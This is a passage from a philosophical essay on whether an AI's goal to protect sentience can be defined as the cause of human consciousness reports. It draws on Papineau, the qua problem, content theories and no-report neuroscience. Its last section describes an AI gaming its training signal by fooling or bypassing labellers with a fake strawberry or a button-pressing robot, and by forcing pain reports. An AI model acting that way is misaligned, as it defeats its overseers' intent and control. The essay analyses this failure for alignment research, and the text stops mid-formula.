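He accepts that our inability to find out what the concept refers to doesn't by itself show that nothing settles it. His further reason is that, in his view, a concept like pain refers to whatever it has the function of tracking, and this one tracks human experiences. P, S and the other candidates all divide humans into the same groups, so the concept could serve that function equally well whichever of them it referred to.

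Somebody who knew the new product's chemistry, origin and use, and still wondered whether it was really whale oil, would be confused. Most people will feel that pain is different, since it doesn't seem confused to know everything about P and S and still wonder whether the double is really in pain. Papineau thinks this is confused too. He blames our dualist instinct, since if pain were something extra, there would be a fact about whether the double had it. He thinks we have this instinct because we think about experiences by having or imagining them, so any scientific description seems to leave them out. Sundström, in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, argues that this explanation is wrong. Robinson, in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, offers another one, which is compatible with dualism and doesn't treat the instinct as a fallacy. If either is right, the comparison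 with whale oil is less persuasive, although there might still be no fact about whether the double is in pain.

Papineau thinks the vagueness is in our word "pain", not in the double's experience. The double's experience feels however it feels, and the only question is whether it is similar enough to human pain for the word to apply. He says the same about whether the double is conscious at all, which is harder to believe, since it seems that a being must either be conscious or not. He replies that cats, fish, slugs, plants, stones and silicon people all have their own ways of being, and he sees no reason why the phrase "like something to be" should divide them sharply into two groups.

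Physicalists who find this view hard to believe may have trouble avoiding it. Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories are false, including the theory that conscious states are brain states.

### Loving a steam engine

Two commenters in an online discussion of illusionism had a similar disagreement, using steam engines as an analogy. One expected consciousness to be something like a piston steam engine. People can build such engines in many ways, but each needs particular parts working together, and no smooth series of intermediate cases connects a rock to an engine. The other imagined someone pointing at a piston steam engine and saying that they love "that thing". They might mean that one engine, all piston steam engines, all engines, or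 all machines to the extent that they resemble it. In the same way, people who say they care about what is going on in their heads have not said how far to generalise, and at one extreme they would care only about themselves.

The causal definition also points at something and leaves its boundaries to be worked out later. The first commenter is right that facts about the world settle some of those boundaries. An engine won't run without a piston, and once scientists understand the mechanism behind human reports, they may find that very few other systems have anything like it. But the silicon double is a difficult case because its mechanism does run. Studying the human mechanism won't settle whether the definition includes the double, just as studying how a steel engine works won't tell you whether somebody who loves "that thing" would love a bronze one.

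### Whether Papineau's position is consistent

Papineau (2002), in *Prospects for the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness*, had already argued that our concepts of experience are vague. This was a chapter of his book *Thinking About Consciousness*. Bermudez (2004), in *Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity*, objected that the book combined four claims that cannot all be true:

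1. Phenomenal properties exist.
2. Every phenomenal property is identical to some material property.
3. Phenomenal concepts refer to those material properties.
4. Phenomenal concepts are vague.

Mole argues in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts* that if pain is a material property, it seems that "pain" must definitely refer to some particular material property, yet Papineau denies that it does.

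Mole's reply uses supervaluation, a method of reasoning with vague words. Under this method, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Mole imagines that a multinational company buys Jones's Brewery and moves production to another site. There may be no answer to whether the new beer is still Jones's beer. If so, it was already unsettled before the sale whether "Jones's beer" meant a beer produced by the original process. But a drinker who pointed to a pint then and said "This is Jones's beer" was still right, because the sentence was true on either reading.

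If P and S were the only two candidates for pain, the method would give these results:

| Sentence | If "pain" means P | If "pain" means S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pain" refers to some material property | true | true | true |
| "Pain" refers to P | true | false | indeterminate |
| The cook who touched the hot pan is in pain | true | true | true |
| The silicon double is in pain | false | true | indeterminate |

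The first two rows give the reply to Bermudez. It is true that "pain" refers to some material property, but there is no particular property of which this is true. Supervaluationists already accept a similarly odd-sounding claim about heaps of sand. They accept that at some number of grains, one more makes a heap, but deny that any given number is definitely the one. Mole adds that Papineau doesn't have to accept supervaluation as a general theory of vagueness. Papineau could make the weaker claim that pain is identical to a material property on every acceptable way of making "pain" precise.

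This makes Papineau's position consistent but gives no reason to believe it. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (*Dialectica*, 2006) finds several problems with his argument and concludes that it fails to establish that the concepts are vague. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, also finds the case unproven. Chin gives the example that in normal humans, above-average height goes with above-average thigh bone length, but nobody thinks it indeterminate which of these "tall" refers to. So two properties can divide humans into the same groups without the word being vague between them. Chin also repeats Antony's point that causal theories of reference are notorious for giving words too many referents. Papineau's problem may therefore come from his theory of reference rather than from anything special about pain.

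Chin also suggests that scientists may still be able to learn more after they run out of creatures to test. They often choose between theories by which gives the best overall explanation, and Papineau doesn't show that this method would fail here. According to Chin, Papineau became less pessimistic in 2007 after seeing how much Block could do with the existing data.

These criticisms help our ordinary word more than they help the causal definition. We know that "tall" is about height because we have an idea of height that doesn't depend on which people are tall. If we have a similar grasp of pain, by direct acquaintance or in some other way, then "pain" may be more precise than Papineau thinks. But an AI with the causal definition has only the reports and whatever explains them, so it would be in the position Papineau describes even if we are not. And if causal theories of reference tend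 to give words too many referents, the builders have reason to worry about a causal definition.

Chin's solution is to let different groups of scientists decide which kind "consciousness" will refer to in their work, once they have discovered several overlapping kinds, much as Chin thinks biologists can with "species". An AI's builders could also choose a kind, but their choice would determine which beings the AI protects, and scientific convenience is a poor guide to that.

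Papineau has suggested that moral concern should guide the choice. According to Chin, Papineau held that if we met a silicon double, we would soon treat it as conscious, and our concern for it would give us a reason to make the word "conscious" precise in a way that included it. He thought it very dangerous to let moral decisions wait for an answer to a supposed further question about consciousness. The causal definition reverses this order, because the AI must find out what causes human reports and decide what else is of the same kind before it has a reason to care about the double.

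### Caloric and stars

In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau argue that illusionists and a posteriori physicalists differ only over how to make the word "conscious" precise, and that neither side is mistaken. They compare the dispute with two episodes in the history of science.

Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. When they discovered in the nineteenth century that heat was not a fluid, they concluded that caloric did not exist. They could have said instead that caloric had turned out to be the energy of moving particles.

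Astronomers once believed that the stars were set in celestial spheres. Later astronomers discovered that there were no spheres, so they gave up that belief but kept talking about stars. They could instead have concluded that there were no stars, only distant sources of light. Illusionists think we should conclude that consciousness doesn't exist, as scientists did with caloric. A posteriori physicalists think we should keep talking about consciousness and give up our false beliefs about it, as astronomers did with stars.

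Brown and Papineau see no reason to accept the natural explanation, that being a fluid was part of what "caloric" meant while being set in a sphere was not part of what "star" meant. A concept must contain enough information to pick something out, because of the qua problem, but not so much that nothing fits it. Between these limits, it makes no difference whether a concept contains some further piece of true information. For example, scientists don't need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the concept of an atom, because all atoms have nuclei and the word refers to the same things either way. They would have to decide only if they discovered that the particles they had been calling atoms had no nuclei.

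Brown and Papineau think something like this has happened to consciousness. Until fairly recently, people generally took for granted that conscious states were not physical, so they never had to decide whether being nonphysical was part of the concept. Now many philosophers believe everything is physical. They can say that conscious states are physical or that conscious states don't exist, and earlier usage doesn't rule out either.

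People already describe illusionism in both ways. Brown and Papineau write that illusionists say there are no conscious states. SelfAwarePatterns' *Illusionism and types of physicalism* (2024), a blog post about their paper, describes illusionism as the view that consciousness exists, but only as abilities such as attention, learning and keeping track of oneself. Kammerer, citing Graziano and Pereboom, notes in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) that on some views the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal.

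Tartaglia disagrees in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, arguing that how we ordinarily conceive of consciousness is a matter of fact, and that we can't make that conception into something it is not. He thinks the ordinary conception clearly conflicts with ordinary physicalism. Brown and Papineau agree that people are strongly inclined to think of consciousness as non-physical, but deny that this makes being non-physical part of the concept. People once found it very natural to think that the stars circled the earth in spheres, but that didn't make circling the earth part of the concept of a star.

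Brown and Papineau's historical evidence is thin, however. In earlier work, Papineau compared caloric with electricity. Scientists once wrongly thought that both were fluids, but they gave up only caloric. He took this to show that they were free to choose. Chin objects that we would need to know more about the history to tell whether scientists had good reasons to treat the two differently. The same could be said of caloric and the stars, which Brown and Papineau discuss only briefly.

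Even if the meaning of a word leaves a choice open, one option may be much more sensible than the other. Brown and Papineau grant that the witch-hunters of Salem would hardly have kept calling the women on trial witches if they had come to believe the women had no supernatural powers. Brown and Papineau suspect that practical considerations favour keeping the word "consciousness", but they don't claim to know. On this view, the people who write an AI's goal would have only practical grounds like these for making the choice.

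### Which machines count, and whether anything does

Brown and Papineau consider the objection that their argument makes it unclear whether cats are conscious. They answer that our concept of consciousness might leave open whether consciousness has to be non-physical and still make it clear that cats meet all the other requirements. The concept might also leave open whether cats or shrimps are conscious, but that would be a separate indeterminacy.

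If it is unsettled whether consciousness must be non-physical, it is also unsettled whether an AI told to protect sentience has anything to protect. An AI that learned the word from human usage could adopt the illusionists' reading and conclude that the cook isn't sentient, without being wrong about her brain or about the word. The causal definition avoids this problem unless the builders add a requirement that sentience be non-physical. If they leave that requirement out, they would be treating sentience the way astronomers treated stars.

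This decides only how to use a word, not what matters. Brown and Papineau make a similar point about free will. Philosophers who disagree about whether physical law can govern free choices can still ask, without using the phrase "free will", whether it is right to punish people whose choices it governs. Likewise, we can ask whether we should stop what is going on in the cook's brain without deciding whether to call it conscious.

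The choice between P and S affects which machines count. If sentience requires P, the AI would protect humans, and animals with the same chemistry, but no silicon machine. Patel's worry about trillions of sentient AIs would then not apply to AIs that run on silicon. If sentience requires only S, the AI would protect any machine with the same structure as a human brain. The number of such machines would depend on how much detail S included. Under the supervaluation method, the cook would clearly qualify for protection, but the definition would not settle how the AI should treat the double.

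If Papineau is right, the AI couldn't settle this by doing more research, because there would be nothing left to discover. De Blanc's method might give the double some fraction of a human being's value, as it did with one square of his corridor, but nobody should decide how much the double's pain matters by comparing the structures of two models. The AI might also choose the reading easiest to satisfy, such as one excluding every machine whose welfare would take a lot of resources to protect. To prevent this, its builders would have to specify which features of a human brain another being could lack and still be sentient. They would have to do so before anyone knew which features produce the reports.

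## Does the definition pick out the experience or the machinery that reports it?

Papineau's silicon double shows how hard it is to say what else counts as the same kind of cause, but it is also unclear which cause to start with. The serious candidates among the steps that lead the cook to say "I am in pain" are the first-order state that registers the damage, which many physicalists would identify with the pain itself, and the introspective machinery that represents this state to her. If an AI picked the first-order state, it would protect anything that can be hurt, whereas picking the introspective machinery would lead it to protect anything that can represent itself as hurt.

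### An echidna is also a mammal

Philosophers of language met this difficulty when they tried to explain how words for animals come to refer. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes the classic statement by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny. Someone points at an echidna and names its kind. According to the causal theory, the name applies to everything with the same underlying nature as the sample. But the animal is an echidna, a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, and pointing at it doesn't settle which of these kinds is being named. According to Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, Sterelny named this the qua problem in 1983. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to explain what makes the name apply to the animal as an echidna rather than as a mammal. The same problem arises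 with parts and wholes, since people named the whole Moon even though for most of history they could see only one side of it.

Definitions that point to examples of consciousness have the same problem. John Searle defined consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when we wake from dreamless sleep and continue until we fall asleep again. Block objects in *Concepts of Consciousness* that this "points to too many things". It covers both phenomenal consciousness and what he calls access consciousness, which a representation has when the brain broadcasts it for free use in reasoning and in the rational control of action, including speech. The causal definition is especially vulnerable to this objection because it identifies consciousness through reports. Nobody can sincerely report a state without some access to it, so wherever an AI found an experience behind a report, it would also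 find access.

Devitt and Sterelny's remedy was to add a description. The person who names the echidna has to think of it under some general heading, such as "animal". The heading must be true of the echidna and narrower than "thing". An AI's builders could likewise write "the experience that causes humans to report that they are conscious", but "experience" is the word they are trying to define. "The sensory state" would be more useful, but it brings back the ontological crisis, because if the AI's later model contains no sensory states, the heading is true of nothing. Reinikainen adds that the words in the heading must also have acquired a reference somehow. If naming always requires a true description, it is hard to see where the first descriptions came from, and children learn "dog" before "animal".

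Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged more to psychology than to philosophy. That may be a good answer for human speakers, since people who learn the word "dog" evidently end up with a word for dogs, whatever goes on in their heads. But an AI won't generalise as people do unless its builders arrange it, so the builders need a rule for choosing among the causes. The four rules below come mostly from work on what words and brain states are about, and nobody seems to have proposed them for this purpose.

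### The cause that all the reports share

P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher suggested that people who name a kind observe several properties in their samples and conjecture that some underlying property is, in the words Reinikainen quotes, "a common constituent of the total causes" of each observed property. An AI could apply this to reports of consciousness by collecting a great many, listing everything that helped to cause each one, and keeping whatever appeared on every list.

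The AI would rule out the burn, because people also report headaches. But it would be left with far too many other causes, including a heartbeat, a supply of oxygen and knowledge of a language. It could rule these out by comparing consciousness reports with other speech, such as remarks about the weather, which needs them too. It would then be looking for a cause that consciousness reports share and other speech lacks, and the introspective mechanism is an obvious candidate.

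Reinikainen's own solution borrows from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and Papineau the idea of a super-explanatory property, which explains many of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. The molecular structure of water, for example, explains its boiling point, its freezing point and its power as a solvent. Being a cat, which for Reinikainen is largely a matter of genes and ancestry, explains why an animal has whiskers and hunts. Having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal explains too little. He concludes that "cat" can refer to cats without the help of a description.

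When the cook burns herself, she also snatches her hand away, holds it under the cold tap, is short with the waiter and takes more care with the pan the next day. The first-order state helps to explain all of this as well as what she says, while the introspective representation explains her words and perhaps a little more. So this version of the rule favours the pain, but only if the AI considers all of these effects. The causal definition mentions only judgements and reports, so the AI's builders would have to add the rest. Reinikainen also restricts his argument to observable kinds such as elephants and gold, and does not extend it to highly theoretical terms such as "electron". "Sentience" may be more like "electron" to an AI that knows of experience only through its effects.

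### The cause that varies with the reports

Scientists constantly pick out one cause among many. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes philosophers who think scientists do this for good reasons, favouring causes with features such as specificity, stability or proportionality. An AI could similarly choose the cause whose changes best match changes in the reports.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, examine exact versions of this idea, which its proponents use to say what a brain state represents. Chris Eliasmith's version is that the state represents whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it across all conditions. Marius Usher's is that a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ when, for every rival j,

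P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The first condition requires Sᵢ to make Rᵢ more probable than anything else does. The second requires Sᵢ to be more probable given Rᵢ than given any other representation. If one group of neurons responds to dogs and another to mammals in general, the first group represents dogs, because a dog is more likely to be present when that group is active than when the other is.

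Artiga and Sebastián mainly object that the rule tends to pick out the nearest cause. For example, a region of the brain responds to faces, and researchers usually say that it represents them. But signals from a face reach the region through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the region's activity normally depends more closely on the thalamus than on the face. The rule therefore implies that the region represents activity in the thalamus.

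Some invented numbers show what this would do to the cook. Suppose that each step in her series occurs with probability 0.9 if the step before it occurred, and with probability 0.1 if it did not. The probability that she says "I am in pain" is then:

- 0.90 given the judgement
- 0.82 given the introspective representation
- 0.76 given the first-order state
- 0.70 given the pain signal
- 0.66 given the burn

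The order would be the same with other figures, as long as each step makes the next step more likely but not certain, and affects the report only through that next step. If the AI counts the judgement as part of the effect, the introspective representation ranks first. The first-order state does not rank first in either case.

Eliasmith suggests a further requirement, that a state represents something only if no computation inside the system connects the two. This is meant to rule out the thalamus as the thing represented and leave the face. In the cook's case, it would rule out every serious candidate, because they are all inside her brain. That would leave the burn, so the AI would end up protecting burns. Artiga and Sebastián reject the requirement partly because some brain states represent other brain states.

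More sophisticated uses of probability may not help. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight basic theories that rely only on causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Each theory had to be able to select a middle link in a causal chain over the earlier and later ones. It also had to allow for error, so that a belief about dogs does not become a belief about dogs-or-distant-foxes just because a distant fox sometimes triggers it. Some theories met the first requirement and some met the second, but none met both, and an AI would need to meet both. A frightened patient may say that the dentist's drill hurts when it only vibrates, and the AI should not add fear and vibration to its definition of pain.

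The rule also picks out different causes depending on which cases the AI compares. The cook's introspective machinery hardly changes over a single day, so what she says depends largely on whether something has hurt her. When the AI compares the cook with a newborn baby, the main difference may be the machinery, because a hot pan can injure both but only the cook can report it.

### The state that introspection has the function of tracking

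Artiga and Sebastián think functions might succeed where statistics fail. Some predators avoid bees and the harmless droneflies that look like them. If droneflies are more common, the predator's alarm occurs more often with droneflies than with bees. But we can make sense of the predator ignoring easy food only if its alarm means something like "bee". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out a theory that Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state acquires this function when evolution or learning selects it for indicating that thing.

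If the introspective mechanism's function is to indicate states such as the one that registers a burn, then the AI should protect those states. Of the four rules, this one is the most useful to anyone who wants the definition to pick out the experience, because it picks out what is represented rather than the representation. It also allows for error, so the AI can treat the dental patient's introspection as malfunctioning and need not revise its account of pain to fit his case.

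Dretske used bacteria to show that it can be hard to say what a detector has the function of indicating. Some bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud of the sea floor. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate the direction of the mud, but correct if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection for finding the mud was also selection for following the field, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field. Similarly, introspection can detect a first-order state only through the signals that the state sends, so evolution could not have selected it for tracking the state without also selecting it for tracking the signals.

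Dretske first answered that a creature represents the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer signals could then be what it represents instead. Barry Loewer replied that a creature stops learning when it dies, so its list is eventually complete. It is also doubtful that people learn new ways to detect their own pain the way they learn new signs of rain.

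The rule also depends on what introspection is for, which nobody has established. On Graziano's theory, the attention schema helps the brain control attention, so an AI that followed this rule might protect attention and disregard pain. The AI would also have to apply the rule only once, because the first-order state presumably has a function too, which is to indicate damage, and applying the rule again would lead the AI back to the burn.

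### The most natural kind

Under David Lewis's rule, when several candidates fit speakers' beliefs equally well, a word refers to the most natural of them. Lewis counts the fundamental entities of physics as perfectly natural, and other things as more natural the closer they are to these. Chalmers gives the example of "gold", which refers to the element and not to a mixed class of the element and fool's gold. An AI following Lewis would prefer a cause with a single, unified nature to a mixture of different things.

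Nobody knows which candidate this favours. The brain may register pain, colour and sound in different ways but represent them all with one compact mechanism, which would make the mechanism the more natural kind. Or it may have many ways of introspecting and one common form of sensory activity, which would make the sensory activity more natural. By Lewis's measure, an impulse in a nerve fibre is probably more natural than anything later in the cook's series, because it is easier to define in physical terms. Chalmers suspects that conscious states are themselves fundamental. If he is right, experience would be as natural as anything could be, but an AI that studied only brains would not include it among its candidates.

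As with causes, Chalmers thinks that naturalness should not overrule well-informed speakers. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. He allows that naturalness may settle cases where speakers' dispositions give no answer or are irrational. This view seems about right for an AI too. If the tidiest cause of human reports turned out to be absent in newborns, most people would take that as a sign the AI had found the wrong cause.

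### Which reports to start from

All four rules require a set of reports, and changing the set may change the result. No experiment has established the reasoning that follows, and it still needs testing.

If the AI begins with reports of pain alone, it will compare them with occasions when the same people, with the same introspective machinery, say that nothing hurts. The machinery works in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, and the search should lead towards a state that is present only when people hurt. If the AI then adds reports of seeing red and hearing a bell, it must look for a cause that all three kinds of report share. The pain state does not cause the new reports, but the introspective machinery appears to qualify. On Papineau's account, problem reports might instead lead the AI to a bias that has little to do with either pain or red.

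One objection to the second step is that reports of pain, red and bells may share a cause in the first-order states themselves. The reports may be alike because they are all reports of experiences, and the brain may have some feature that makes a first-order state an experience whether or not anything introspects it. To test this, researchers could find what the three kinds of state have in common and check whether it persists when the subject is neither introspecting nor reporting.

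The AI would also need to distinguish reports of consciousness from other statements that use mental words. Chalmers discusses experiments by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who found that ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that people have no single category that covers both. Chalmers's explanation is that mental words have a functional reading and a phenomenal one, and that "pain" suggests the phenomenal reading more strongly than "see" does. If so, many statements like "I see red" describe the colour of an object rather than an experience. An AI that treated them all as consciousness reports would identify the cause of successful colour detection, an ability that cameras also have.

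### Rivalry without reports

Neuroscientists have a practical reason to separate experience from report. A brain scan of someone reporting what they see shows the activity involved in seeing mixed with the activity involved in reporting. *No-report paradigms* (2015) argues that asking for reports had biased the search for the neural basis of consciousness for decades.

An early attempt to separate them, by Stefan Frässle and colleagues in 2014, used binocular rivalry. When each eye receives a different picture, people usually see one picture for a while and then the other, although nothing on the screens has changed. Earlier studies had found activity in the frontal and parietal cortex when the picture switched, and researchers had taken this to mean that higher-order processes were essential to conscious experience. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes how Frässle's team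 tested the idea. One eye saw a grating that moved left and the other a grating that moved right. Eyes follow a moving pattern by reflex and then jump back, so the experimenters could tell from the eye movements which grating a person was seeing. They compared two pairs of conditions:

- Rivalry or replay. In replay, the experimenters physically switched the picture on the screen to imitate the changes that occur in rivalry.
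- Active or passive. People either reported each switch or simply watched.

Rivalry produced more frontal activity than replay did when people reported what they saw, but this difference almost disappeared when they only watched. Frässle's team concluded that the extra frontal activity came from introspection and reporting and did not cause the changes in what people saw.

People saw alternating pictures in replay as well as in rivalry, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever activity the two experiences shared. The comparison shows what starts a switch but much less about what makes the picture conscious, so it only appears to provide the separation of seeing from reporting that an AI would need. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, warned in reply to Frässle's team that researchers who try to remove the consequences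 of experience may also exclude relevant evidence. Naber and Brascamp (2015), in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, replied that the frontal activity linked to switches was strongly diminished in passive viewing, and suggested that distinguishing concepts more carefully could help resolve the debate. Later recordings complicated the result, because when macaques watched rival moving patterns without reporting what they saw, bursts of slow activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex came before the switches.

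Much of this argument is about the front and the back of the brain. Block (2019) regards that debate as a proxy for a more fundamental one about whether consciousness is cognitive or perceptual. This matters to the causal definition because a perceptual account would place the cook's pain closer to the first-order state, while a cognitive account would place it closer to the machinery that uses that state.

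Block also argues, in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it*, that people can keep thinking about what they see even when they don't have to report it. A person lying in a scanner with no task may well notice that the grating has changed and wonder when it will change again. Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, summarise his point as the claim that the absence of a report is consistent with extensive private cognition. Block thinks researchers need an experiment in which people don't think about the percept after it occurs. He believed that Jan Brascamp and colleagues had already designed one. They made the switches between the two eyes' images so inconspicuous that viewers could not report them, and found negligible frontal and parietal activity.

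Phillips and Morales were not persuaded that this solves the problem. One reason for doubt is that if a viewer cannot tell that a switch has taken place, the experimenters need some other evidence that her experience changed. The difficulty is greater for an AI, because the causal definition identifies sentience by its role in producing judgements, while Block's ideal experiment is meant to detect experience where no judgement occurs. The AI could learn about the first-order state from such an experiment only if it already had grounds for thinking that the same state causes judgements on other occasions.

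### Two theories in one experiment

The largest recent test bears on how far along the series consciousness lies, though it did not examine introspection directly. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that worked with advocates of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The two sides had agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for certain targets, so they clearly saw most of the pictures without having to report them. The researchers measured brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy.

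Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would hold the content of the experience, and stay synchronised, for as long as the picture lasted. Activity there lasted as long as the picture, but the areas did not stay synchronised. Global workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would carry the content and show a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers could read some content from frontal areas, but other features were poorly represented there, and the second burst was mostly missing.

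Neither theory was well supported, and an AI could not use the result to choose between them. Because the participants saw all of the pictures, the experiment also could not show what distinguishes a seen picture from an unseen one. It does suggest that activity in the back of the brain tracks the duration of an experience more closely than activity in the front does. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, Block reports a similar pattern in recordings from inside the skull. Researchers could decode high-level features of what people saw from the prefrontal cortex, but not low-level ones, and only momentarily even when people went on looking. A person who stares at a face presumably goes on seeing it. If the frontal activity that prepares her to talk about the face is brief, it is a poor candidate for the experience of seeing it, though it may well be the start of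 a report. Defenders of the frontal theories have cited some of the same findings as support.

### Sight without reports and reports without sight

Brain damage can separate processing from report more drastically than any experiment on healthy people. Patients with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex. When an experimenter flashes something where they say they see nothing and makes them guess, they often choose correctly between two places, two directions of movement, or an X and an O. Block does not count this information as access conscious because the patients do not freely use it to reason or guide their actions.

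Anton's syndrome is roughly the reverse. Patients are blind because of damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, but they insist that they can see. They may describe objects that aren't there, or walk into furniture and blame poor lighting.

| Condition | Visual processing | What the patient says |
|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Enough for accurate guesses | "I see nothing there" |
| Anton's syndrome | Too little to see the room | "I can see" |

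Blindsight and Anton's syndrome show that reports about vision can fail to match visual processing in both directions. They don't establish that blindsight is processing without experience, or that Anton's syndrome is the reporting machinery running by itself. A blindsight patient might have a faint experience that she does not count as seeing, and a patient with Anton's syndrome might have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight.

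Patients with Anton's syndrome also show that the result of the shared-cause rule depends on which reports the AI accepts. If the AI includes their reports of seeing, ordinary visual processing is no longer common to all such reports, and the rule picks out something closer to the machinery that produces them. If it excludes their reports as mistaken, the rule can still pick out the visual state. A doctor can easily show that a patient is wrong about the room by checking what he says about it, but this doesn't settle whether he is also wrong about his experience, which is what the AI was trying to find out. The function rule works better here because it lets the AI treat the patient's introspection as malfunctioning, provided that the AI has already worked out what introspection is supposed to do.

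### Why the AI still needs reports

Even with better instruments, an AI would still need reports to study experience, as the rivalry experiment shows. *The No-Report Paradigm* points out that Frässle's team could use eye movements in place of reports only because they had first shown that the movements correlated with what people said they saw. Any other indicator, such as pupil size or a pattern of brain activity, would need a similar check. If the indicator and the reports later disagree, the instrument can't show which of them to believe.

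*The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness* examines no-report experiments and several other proposals, including studying consciousness as a natural kind. It concludes that the puzzle remains and recommends humility for now. An AI could still make limited progress by starting with reports made in good conditions, finding the first-order states that go with them, and then looking for those states in people who cannot speak. This would extend a pattern established by reports, and the AI's confidence should fall as the cases become less like the original ones.

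The causal definition therefore does not settle whether sentience is the experience or the machinery that reports it. An AI that interpreted the definition statistically would probably settle on the machinery, because it fits the wording more closely. The builders could direct the AI towards the first-order state by adding that it should look for what introspection represents, count that state's other effects as well as speech, and begin with plain reports such as "it hurts". These additions would still leave the experience unprotected if experience is something other than the first-order state.

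The table shows which beings would count as sentient on four readings. It uses the fixed reading of the definition, so a being can count without being able to speak. The machine in the last column has a working copy of the human introspective mechanism but no states that register damage, colour or sound, so its reports of pain don't refer to any state it has. Muehlhauser's colour program is simpler than this machine. The entries for newborns and octopuses are guesses about what research would find, and the octopus entry also depends on how similar two things must be to count as "the same kind".

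| What the definition picks out | Adult human | Newborn | Octopus | Machine with only the reporting mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first-order state | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| The first-order state, but only when introspection represents it | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| The introspective mechanism | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Whatever produces problem reports | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the mechanism also produces the puzzlement |

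## Could an AI be made to aim at the cause and not at the report?

Even if philosophers agreed that the causal definition should pick out the first-order state that registers the cook's burn, developers would still have to make an AI pursue that state. They shape what current systems pursue largely by training, which rewards outputs that a person or program judges to be good. When the outputs concern experience, those judgements depend on what people say, so the AI would learn about pain from a signal that arises several steps after the pain.

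### A strawberry on a pedestal

Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates the general problem using the example of an AI whose task is to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person puts various objects on the pedestal, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. They want the AI to aim at the strawberry itself, but they can indicate it only through her judgement and her button press.

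After training, the AI can itself put objects in the room. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Both produce the signal that marks success without giving the people what they wanted. Adding a third person with an override button would only give the AI somebody else to fool or bypass.

One reason to expect this failure is that the wrong concept predicts the labels better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept of a strawberry can't explain that label, but "whatever makes the button go down" can. It also explains the correct labels, because a strawberry on the pedestal is one of the things that make the button go down. A concept near the end of the causal series takes account of everything earlier in it, including events that a concept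 near the beginning would miss. An AI that understands the whole series and aims only for accuracy will therefore always do best by using the last link.

Experiments make the problem worse. An AI that was unsure which concept people meant could press the button itself while the pedestal was empty, but the press would count as a positive label and so favour the wrong concept. Every experiment of this kind has the same result, because the label always comes from the last event in the series. The AI may also behave well for a long time first. If it learns about fruit early and about human psychology only later, it will already be very capable by the time it can form the better-fitting concept.

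Each part of the story has a counterpart in reports of pain:

| Strawberry | Pain |
|---|---|
| The strawberry on the pedestal | The first-order state that registers damage |
| The second person's judgement | The introspective representation and the judgement "it hurts" |
| The button press | The spoken report |
| The slip on the banana peel | A waiter with a burned hand tells his employer that he is fine |
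| The plastic strawberry | A suggestion that convinces a nervous patient that a harmless vibration hurts |
| The robot that presses the button | A device that makes somebody's mouth say "it hurts" |

An AI could test whether pain is the first-order state or the trigger of the report by using the device on a comfortable person. The person would report pain, and the AI would conclude that pain is whatever triggers such reports.

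Pain is harder to point to than a strawberry for two reasons. First, anyone who suspects that a strawberry is plastic can bite it, but only the patient can check a patient's pain that directly, and the patient's answer is another report. Second, the people in the strawberry example never mention the button when they state the goal, whereas the causal definition explicitly mentions reports, so an AI that protected whatever triggers reports would be following its instructions fairly literally.

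### The cost of thirty errors

How strongly the labels favour the wrong concept depends on how often reports and experience disagree. One way to work this out is the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets it out in its simplest form, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one with the smallest total

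L(H) + L(D | H),

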